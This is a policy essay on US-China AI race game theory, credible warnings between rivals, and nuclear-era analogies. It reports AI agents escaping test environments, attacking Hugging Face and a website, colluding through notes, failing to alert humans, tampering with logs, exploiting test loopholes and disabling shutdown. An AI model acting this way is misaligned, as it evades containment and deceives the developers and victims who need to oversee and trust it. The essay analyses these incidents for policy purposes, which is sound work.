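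This reasoning is sound, but it is a lot for a listener to accept. An official can see a system's power in a demonstration, but can judge the danger that it will escape only through an argument about future systems. Chinese leaders who trust their own companies more than American ones might well believe in the prize and regard the danger as an American problem. An American who briefs them should therefore spend more time on how the system failed than on how much it achieved, though they may not believe the account.

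### How much losing matters

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the answer depends on.

| Change to the example | Racing is best regardless below | Holding back is best regardless above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 28% |
| Winning is worth 300 | 26% | 48% |
| Winning is worth 50 | 2% | 21% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe | 8% | Never |
| One racer is as dangerous as two | 6% | Never |
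| Catastrophe costs 10,000 | 1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe costs only 100 | 44% | 88% |

A government that considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe will never hold back alone, however much it fears one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for this extreme case in a model that many later ones build on. In the model, teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends on how careful the winner was.

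In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful project is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility and runs from 0 to 1, so losing is at worst as bad as a disaster. More hostility always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes the possibility that a disaster could be many times worse than losing, which the earlier model leaves out. That is the main reason the newer model allows a stable pause between rivals who badly want to win.

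Katzke and Futerman show how fear of losing can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington does not, and considers this just as bad. Washington will go ahead because that is the smaller risk. They argue that the 20% can change. If Washington came to believe that China would not build the system, it would have no reason to run the 10% risk.

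In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in steps. At first, racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because it would be so dangerous, but the dilemma remains. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, since the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still never worse than holding back, so a nervous government would race.

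Only the last change Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make produces an assurance game. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would limit the dangers and bring other benefits. A sceptic would dispute this step because it assumes the two governments can cooperate well enough to get those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but here the order depends on how well cooperation would work.

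They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and worry that a state that acts on it will provoke the race it feared. The question matters because, as the table above shows, if one racer is as dangerous as two, a government that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

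Both pairs of writers advise against racing, but a negotiator could not easily use both arguments at once. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and infer that the race would be disastrous. An American who repeated their argument in Beijing would be endorsing the claim that winning brings such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about that advantage are safer to repeat, because a listener who accepts them has less reason to race even if he dismisses the danger.

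### What the rivals know, and who is ahead

Governments that discuss AI risk will probably learn something about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this could be harmful. Suppose two teams with maximum hostility are racing. Each team's skill can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and complete safety sets a team back by 1 on the same scale. If neither team knows even its own skill, their formulas give no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If both know everything, it rises to 42%, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Halving the hostility lowers the last two figures to about 19% and 23%.

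Emery-Xu and colleagues trace this result partly to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Because research also involves luck, their model gives the weaker side some chance of winning. When luck matters a good deal, a team gains less by cutting corners, and open information is safer than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close have less reason to gamble. The older warning holds only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Both models fix in advance how decisive a lead is, which real governments would have to guess.

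In one of their historical cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped that Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind, but he offered no proof, and the US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were well ahead. Instead, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. A government that exaggerates its AI capabilities to alarm a rival could get the same response.

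In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) view openness more favourably because their players can change course. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the companies can see each other speed up, they can respond, and the prospect of a future race helps restrain both. If they can hide their progress, one can cheat and build a lead before the other reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot detect or punish cheating.

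The results follow the same pattern as the worked example. Both companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies could. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

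In the paper's main version of restraint, the company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. The leader stops once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either the research or its rival catches up. The two hold back together only after that. If this carried over to governments, an American president would have to let China close the gap before Beijing slowed down, and few presidents would want to defend that in public.

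*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar case, called "subversion". A state with a large lead can pause and still expect to win, while the state behind it sees a small chance to overtake and races. Fear of catastrophe can thus slow the leader without slowing the follower. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, has a more hopeful result for moderately hostile rivals, in which the follower avoids using the risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of lead.

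The meaning of "pausing" varies across this work. In the formulas of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, when both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. This is closer to a careful race than to a ban, and a government that expected to lose might object to it as strongly as to a reckless race.

### Presidents, companies and probabilities

All these models treat each player as a single decision-maker, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists among its limitations. The party in power in Washington has to think about the next election, so it may value a quick success more than safety ten years away. Companies build the systems, and a company has less to lose than a country. Suppose a company counts catastrophe as the end of its business, worth −100, and ignores everyone else's losses. With the other numbers unchanged, it would race against a rival that had stopped as long as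 p was below 44%. A president who put p at 20% and trusted Beijing would want a joint halt, while the laboratories he had to restrain would still want to race. Convincing a government therefore works only if it can also control its companies.

A shared value of p is harder to justify. The 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* comes from surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, and had no special knowledge of what would happen if two governments raced. The harm from a catastrophe is just as uncertain. If it were set at 10,000 rather than 1,000, a p of 4% would be enough to make restraint the best choice regardless. Two ministers could therefore agree on p but want different policies, if one expects a bad accident and the other expects extinction.

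Each government also has to guess the other's estimate. Suppose both privately put p at 20%, but each thinks the other puts it at 3%. Each expects the other to race, so both race, although either would have stopped if it had known what the other believed. Each government needs evidence that the other is already afraid, and neither needs to become more afraid itself. Speeches about human control provide little of that evidence, because leaders would make them whether or not they were afraid.

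The assumption of a single winner affects both the prize and the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state could dominate a rival by being one step ahead, and suggest it might need a lead of perhaps fifteen steps. They also doubt that a state could keep such a lead, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull ahead before anyone could catch up, but they answer that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control. They admit that none of these arguments is conclusive.

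If the race has no clear winner, the side that is behind may still build a dangerous system of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as that side's precautions matter more, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. A government considering stopping alone would find this discouraging, because its rival could still cause a catastrophe.

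Doubts about the value of winning have the opposite effect on a joint deal. If the governments that put p at 20% and 3% both came to believe that winning is worth 50 rather than 100, racing would be the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if p were below about 2%. Each government would therefore hold back if it trusted the other, even though neither had become more afraid. The less worried government would still need to be about 89% confident that its rival would keep its word.

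## Making a warning that a rival will believe

An American official who tells Beijing that advanced AI is dangerous risks nothing by saying so, and the United States would benefit if China slowed down in response. A Chinese listener who knows this will discount the warning, even if it is true, because an official who saw no danger would have the same reason to give it. Chinese warnings to Washington have the same weakness.

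Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk a careful listener can believe. To apply their model with invented numbers, suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and only Washington knows the level. Beijing would want to slow its AI development by an amount equal to the danger, but Washington, as a competitor, would like China to slow by 10 more than that.

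If Beijing knows about this difference, Washington can credibly say only that the danger is below 30 or that it is above 30. Beijing would respond to "below 30" by slowing by 15 and to "above 30" by slowing by 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. It could not trust a more exact figure, because Washington would be tempted to exaggerate. If Washington wanted China to slow by 25 more than the danger justified, Beijing could learn nothing from anything Washington said. Reassurance is more informative than alarm in this model, since "below 30" covers a much narrower range. A Chinese official might reasonably give more weight to an American hawk's claim that an AI model is safe than to his claim that one is dangerous.

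### What a signal has to cost

A sacrifice, such as halting a project, can be more convincing than a statement. Suppose Beijing would slow down if Washington halted work at an American laboratory, and that this slowdown would be worth 10 to Washington. If Washington is frightened of the work, it would lose only 4 by halting it, so it would do so. If Washington is not frightened, it would lose 15, so it would let the work continue. Beijing can therefore infer from a halt that Washington is frightened. But if a Chinese slowdown were worth 20 to Washington, it would halt the work whether or not it was frightened, and Beijing would learn nothing from the halt. A government therefore has to make a larger sacrifice to be convincing when it has more to gain from being believed.

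Even when a government spends heavily to back a warning, it shows only that it believes the warning, and governments have spent fortunes on mistaken fears. Evidence that the rival can reproduce helps show whether the danger is real. If Chinese engineers run a shutdown test on their own model and the model disables the shutdown command, they don't need to care why the Americans sent the test. The Americans' motives still affect what they choose to send. Washington might share three alarming runs and leave out ninety-seven unremarkable ones, so Chinese engineers should ask for all the logs.

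### Fallout that anyone could measure

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

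Scientists could confirm this danger without relying on a rival's word. Japanese scientists analysed the ash. Over the following years, researchers in several countries measured strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and bones, and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth for scientists to examine. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims.

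In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. There is very good evidence that fallout created public pressure for a ban. The evidence that it produced the treaty is weaker, because nine years had passed since the Bravo test, the Soviet Union had broken a testing moratorium in 1961, and the Cuban Missile Crisis gave both leaders another reason to want an agreement. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty dealt with fallout, the harm that people could measure, but did not stop the arms race. Proof that AI agents escape from test environments might likewise lead to stronger test environments without restricting the development of stronger agents.

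The ash also revealed a feature of the bomb's design that Washington was keeping secret. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the wartime atomic project, deduced from the Japanese findings that much of the bomb's energy came from uranium around its core. A weapons designer could have deduced the same thing.

### Nuclear winter and Gorbachev's memory

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze much of the planet, an effect they called "nuclear winter". American and Soviet scientists had already discussed the idea that autumn over a satellite link between Washington and Moscow. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran their own climate simulation and also found severe cooling.

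The Soviet simulation supported the American warning, but it drew on American climate models, so an error in those models could have affected both results. Later simulations, which treated the oceans and the movement of smoke more realistically, predicted milder cooling. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the most extreme version of nuclear winter was very unlikely. A Chinese laboratory that repeated an American AI test exactly could also repeat its mistakes, so it would do better to design a second test of its own.

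Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act against the danger of nuclear war. If he remembered correctly, the scientists' evidence had reached a leader who could act on it. But he was speaking some fifteen years later, when he headed an environmental organisation and had reason to stress an environmental motive. Historians usually give more weight to the strain of military spending on the Soviet economy, his wider wish to end the confrontation with the West, and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. US intelligence analysts had predicted in 1984 that Moscow would use nuclear winter as propaganda without changing its forces. They underestimated how far Soviet policy would change, but that does not show that climate models caused the change. The nuclear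 winter research probably strengthened a conviction that Gorbachev held for other reasons.

### How Stalin would have read restraint

The hydrogen bomb is a harder case. In October 1949 a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against rushing to build one. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to renounce it as well. President Harry Truman went ahead in January 1950, and people have wondered since whether Stalin would have responded to American restraint.

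In his *Memoirs* (1990), Andrei Sakharov judged that Stalin, his security chief Lavrentiy Beria and the men around them already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and in either case would have kept working on the bomb to exploit it.

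Sakharov worked in the weapons programme at the time and later campaigned against the arms race, so he had good reason to want to believe that restraint would have worked. But he was a young physicist who did not advise Stalin, and he was writing decades later about something that never happened. His judgement was also only about the leaders of that time, and Khrushchev signed the test ban ten years after Stalin's death.

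In the earlier example, Stalin's circle would have thought of many reasons for an American halt and considered fear of the weapon one of the less likely ones. Beijing may react the same way if an American laboratory halts work today. Washington can rule out some of the other explanations by saying what went wrong and letting Chinese engineers check. Truman could hardly have done this, because nobody had built the weapon.

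### A warning that attracted interest

American officials publicly warned for much of the 1990s that terrorists could make biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, its military chief, that the group had become aware of these weapons only when the enemy repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001, and described it in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

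The memo is better evidence than Gorbachev's recollection because Zawahiri wrote it at the time and for a colleague. But he was also arguing for a project and may have simplified how the idea arose. The group's later work on biological weapons seems to have produced nothing usable.

China's government already knows about AI, but an American warning about a particular ability can still make it value winning more. Zawahiri had noticed that the weapons were said to be easy to make. An official who briefs the other side on AI should therefore be especially careful about describing how cheaply the agents did something useful.

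### The agents that got out

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence and experience of it. In 2026 policymakers got some evidence about weaker systems. In April Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had left a test environment, reached the internet and emailed one of the company's researchers. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. In May and June a group of OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and exchanged more than 10,000 messages there, including test answers and ways around their restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*.

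The July attack on Hugging Face was more alarming. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* says that OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skill that included some impossible tasks. Agents escaped their closed environments, left notes for one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. None alerted a human. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with records of their actions. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

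People stopped the agents, so these incidents were not complete losses of control. But the agents had acted against their developers' intentions, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose they were.

Both companies then paused some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes stopping part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

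A company that did not fear its models might have done much of this anyway. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the July attack, and two weeks is a small sacrifice for looking responsible. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it first needed more safeguards. By then, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to pace AI development. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter but did not adopt a formal pause of their own.

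The companies' pauses show little about how worried the government is, and Bessent was still saying in September that the United States could not pause. According to the Center for American Progress, however, the administration had set up a secret licensing system for the most advanced models and used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. An unworried government would avoid restricting its own leading companies this way. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes CCTV's late-August demand for audits of American companies. Washington could have cited its restrictions in reply, but Beijing cannot learn much from unpublished rules.

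### How Chinese readers took the incidents

Two official Chinese reactions in the same week of September suggest how much the form of a warning matters. On Monday 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for both a slowdown and chip controls. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering" would disrupt global cooperation on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). On Thursday the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published an article about the behaviour of the OpenAI agents on the German website. The ministry treated that behaviour as a real and growing danger, warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology, and advised readers to restrict what agents may do and immediately stop any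 that overstep.

Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, made a similar distinction. In June, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), it complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China's AI development when it should have advocated dialogue. In August it covered the Hugging Face attack prominently, in language that ChinaTalk describes as neutral and technical. It drew on the investigators' reports and said researchers could no longer avoid the question of how to stop agents from amplifying risks by working together.

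The intelligence ministry had its own reasons to publish the article. A security agency gains authority when people are afraid, and the article criticised the companies involved for not promptly disclosing a problem they had noticed within weeks. But the article also gave practical advice to people who use agents, which propaganda against OpenAI would not have needed.

Other Chinese commentary presented the attack as an American failure. State-led accounts promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought help from a Chinese one. Hugging Face used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because commercial American models refused to process details of the attack. Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day". An early American account, Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), also described it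 as part of the defence. But ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used it mostly to investigate the attack afterwards.

A rival can also take the danger as a sign of progress. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating. He acknowledged the need for balance but said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Anyone who agrees with him will take an American warning as evidence of how far ahead the Americans are. The Next Web reports that Chinese officials are drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington moves first.

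Many Chinese specialists saw AI agents as both capable and dangerous. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, said that agents can probe for weaknesses around the clock, so defenders must use AI to fight AI. Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the security company Qihoo 360, worried most about their persistence, because an agent can fail ten thousand times without tiring and needs to succeed only once. He wanted firm limits on agents' computing power, permissions and network access. In September China published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control.

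These people evidently believed that agents had behaved dangerously. They recommended containment, monitoring, and models that Chinese organisations can run on their own computers, but none of them proposed that Chinese companies build weaker agents or build them more slowly. Quartz (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blamed the attack on engineering mistakes. An official who accepts that explanation can take the incident seriously and still trust Chinese engineers to avoid a similar one.

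### Why Anthropic makes a poor messenger

Anthropic has published a good deal about its own models' failures, but it may be the American company that Beijing trusts least. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes Chinese outlets that accuse the company of peddling a "China AI threat narrative". Because Anthropic also asks Washington to keep chips from China, a Chinese reader can interpret its warnings about AI as an attempt to win support for those restrictions.

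A rival may reject a company's warning even if it believes the company is sincere. Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked channel that set out China's conditions for talks, wrote that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right", and considered this lack of self-doubt the greatest danger. Further sacrifices to prove Anthropic's sincerity would not persuade a reader who already accepts it. The channel wanted a scientific definition of a safety threat that both countries could accept, rather than one written by an American company. Chinese scientists would need to help write such a definition.

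### Scientists' meetings

The fallout from Bravo led to one of the best-known attempts to make a warning about nuclear weapons that a rival would believe. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell made public a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed in April, days before he died. Nine others signed it, and it cited the Japanese fishermen as proof of how far a hydrogen bomb's effects could spread. Two years later 22 scientists and scholars, including Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the conferences that followed took its name. Soviet participants needed official permission and often repeated official positions, but some had access to Soviet leaders that foreign scientists could rarely get. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the Soviet system made it hard for outside ideas to reach the top, but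 let leaders act on them quickly once they did.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, follow much the same plan. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The participants included Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xi wrote to Yao that June to praise his work. The letter shows that Yao has standing with Xi, but not that Xi shares his view of AI. An American who wants Xi to hear a warning would still do better to convince Yao than to convince a spokesman. The process is slow, and a joint statement by scientists gives a rival little reason to believe a warning unless they also bring results that others can check.

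### Incident reports and shared tests

Published reports reach far more people. OpenAI and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, released Chinese translations of their reports on the July attack, and the science ministry's newspaper used both investigations. A company that describes its own failure risks lawsuits and lost customers, so its report is partly a costly signal. One speaker in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press gave little weight to the charge of hype, arguing that no laboratory would want an incident like this. The outside investigators also provide a check on what the company left out. Zhou asked that reports separate confirmed facts from speculation, because people can now use AI to produce technical analysis that merely looks professional.

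A report with enough detail for a rival to reproduce its findings may also help a criminal copy the attack. Investigators can reduce this risk by describing how the agents behaved and how people detected them, while leaving out the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Engineers in another country could then look for the same behaviour, but could not repeat the attack.

Joint testing could give each government evidence about its own models. Both have mentioned something like it. The August post by Yuyuan Tantian proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm, according to the Center for American Progress. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described plans to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. In the simplest version, engineers from the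 two countries would agree on a test, and each side would run it on its own models at home. Beijing's own results would be enough to persuade it, even if it lied to Washington about them.

A test of how well agents break into computers would measure danger, but it would also rank the agents by their usefulness as weapons. The shutdown test shows whether a model obeys but reveals little about how powerful it is, so it would be easier to share and would do less to show a rival what it could gain from powerful AI.

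Leaders' statements prove the least about the danger, but they make the other channels safer to use. Days after Washington stepped up its technology restrictions, the two presidents pledged in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese engineer who discusses failed tests with Americans can now say he is carrying out Xi's policy.

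Prompt disclosure would matter most if an American AI agent broke into an important Chinese system, the kind of accident that Xiao warns could look like an attack. If Washington used the planned incident channel to deny an attack, Beijing would have little reason to believe it unless Washington had a record of admitting such failures early. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it.

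Most of the failures published so far involve American models. One exception comes from Frontier Security, a US company, which reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. Chinese officials can discount that finding as a competitor's claim. They would find it much harder to dismiss if Moonshot repeated the test and published the result.

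## Adding pressure from a technological lead and chip controls

A government can believe a warning about AI and still keep building, because it thinks it can win or that losing would be unacceptable. Some American officials and companies conclude that appeals to safety work only from a position of strength. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could hold talks with China about AI because America was ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the same month, makes the argument at greater length.

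### What a lead is supposed to buy

Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It thinks that these measures could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that the prospects for productive safety talks are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on trade.

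A lead might help in two ways. First, it gives the leader room to slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China continues at full speed. American laboratories could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for fourteen, before China drew level. Either way, they would finish seven months behind their original schedule, so the United States can't delay for longer than its lead without falling behind, unless China slows down too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. To gain that much time without China's help, the United States would need the whole lead his company hopes for.

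A lead may also give the follower a reason to negotiate. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the two governments were equally likely to win a race. Suppose instead that the leader wins four times out of five. If there is no catastrophe, the follower can now expect −20 from a race and the leader 70, compared with 30 each if both hold back. The follower should therefore want a deal even if it sees no danger, while the leader will prefer one only if it sees at least a 4% chance of catastrophe. But if p is the chance of catastrophe when both race, a follower that raced while the leader held back would still average 100 − 880p. That beats the 30 from holding back when p is below about 8%, so a lead does not remove the follower's temptation to break an agreement.

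### How far ahead the United States is

Most measurements put the American lead well below a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026. The article adds two months to that because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months. Anthropic's paper estimates the lead at "at least several months", so its figure of 12 to 24 months is a goal.

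The gap in compute, meaning processing power, is much wider. America's top laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as China's, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese laboratories recover half of that through distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones.

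Any conversion of a processor advantage into months of lead is rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would make a sixteenfold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so the institute's figure implies just over three months per doubling, if every doubling adds the same amount of time.

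That gives an idea of what stricter controls could achieve. The institute had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The table shows what would happen if China lost all of this rented and smuggled compute, or if American laboratories gave up half of their own compute. It assumes that distillation continues to save China six and a half months.

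| Change | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| American laboratories use half their compute | About 10 months | About 3 months |
| China loses all rented and smuggled compute | About 15 months | About 9 months |

Chip controls alone would therefore not produce a 12-month lead, even if officials enforced them perfectly. Officials would also have to end distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says, on early evidence, that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

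ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese laboratories make progress partly by following American ones closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But delaying a model's release does not slow its development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so longer delays before release would not have stopped them.

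### Amodei's essay and Beijing's answer

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in the United States. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

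He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want companies to stop training models. The essay describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

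In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to overseas data centres. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also that global pacing would need China's cooperation. He saw no conflict between these positions. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX broadly endorsed the September essay but did not address its proposals on China, as TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* points out.

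The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded on Sunday with an editorial that called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The foreign ministry's complaint about fearmongering followed on Monday. Its spokesman also condemned "confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. But Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before.

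These critics objected to containment. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiang did not say that AI was safe. The Global Times warned that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. His article also described American models as weapons, so he was probably at least as concerned about hostile use as about escaped agents.

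The Center for American Progress reports that in late August China's state broadcaster asked for talks to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Beijing's answers to Amodei kept to that distinction. Xi and Trump met on 24 September, and within a day Washington announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

So an angry public response did not prevent an agreement on risk, and Beijing made one while the chip controls stayed in force. This does not show that the controls led Beijing to negotiate, because the governments had planned to discuss AI risks before Amodei wrote his essay, as a follow-up to the presidents' meeting in May. They also agreed to report incidents, which is a much smaller concession than slowing down. The agreement leaves open a question from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society: if Washington wants China to cooperate on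 the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the most advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

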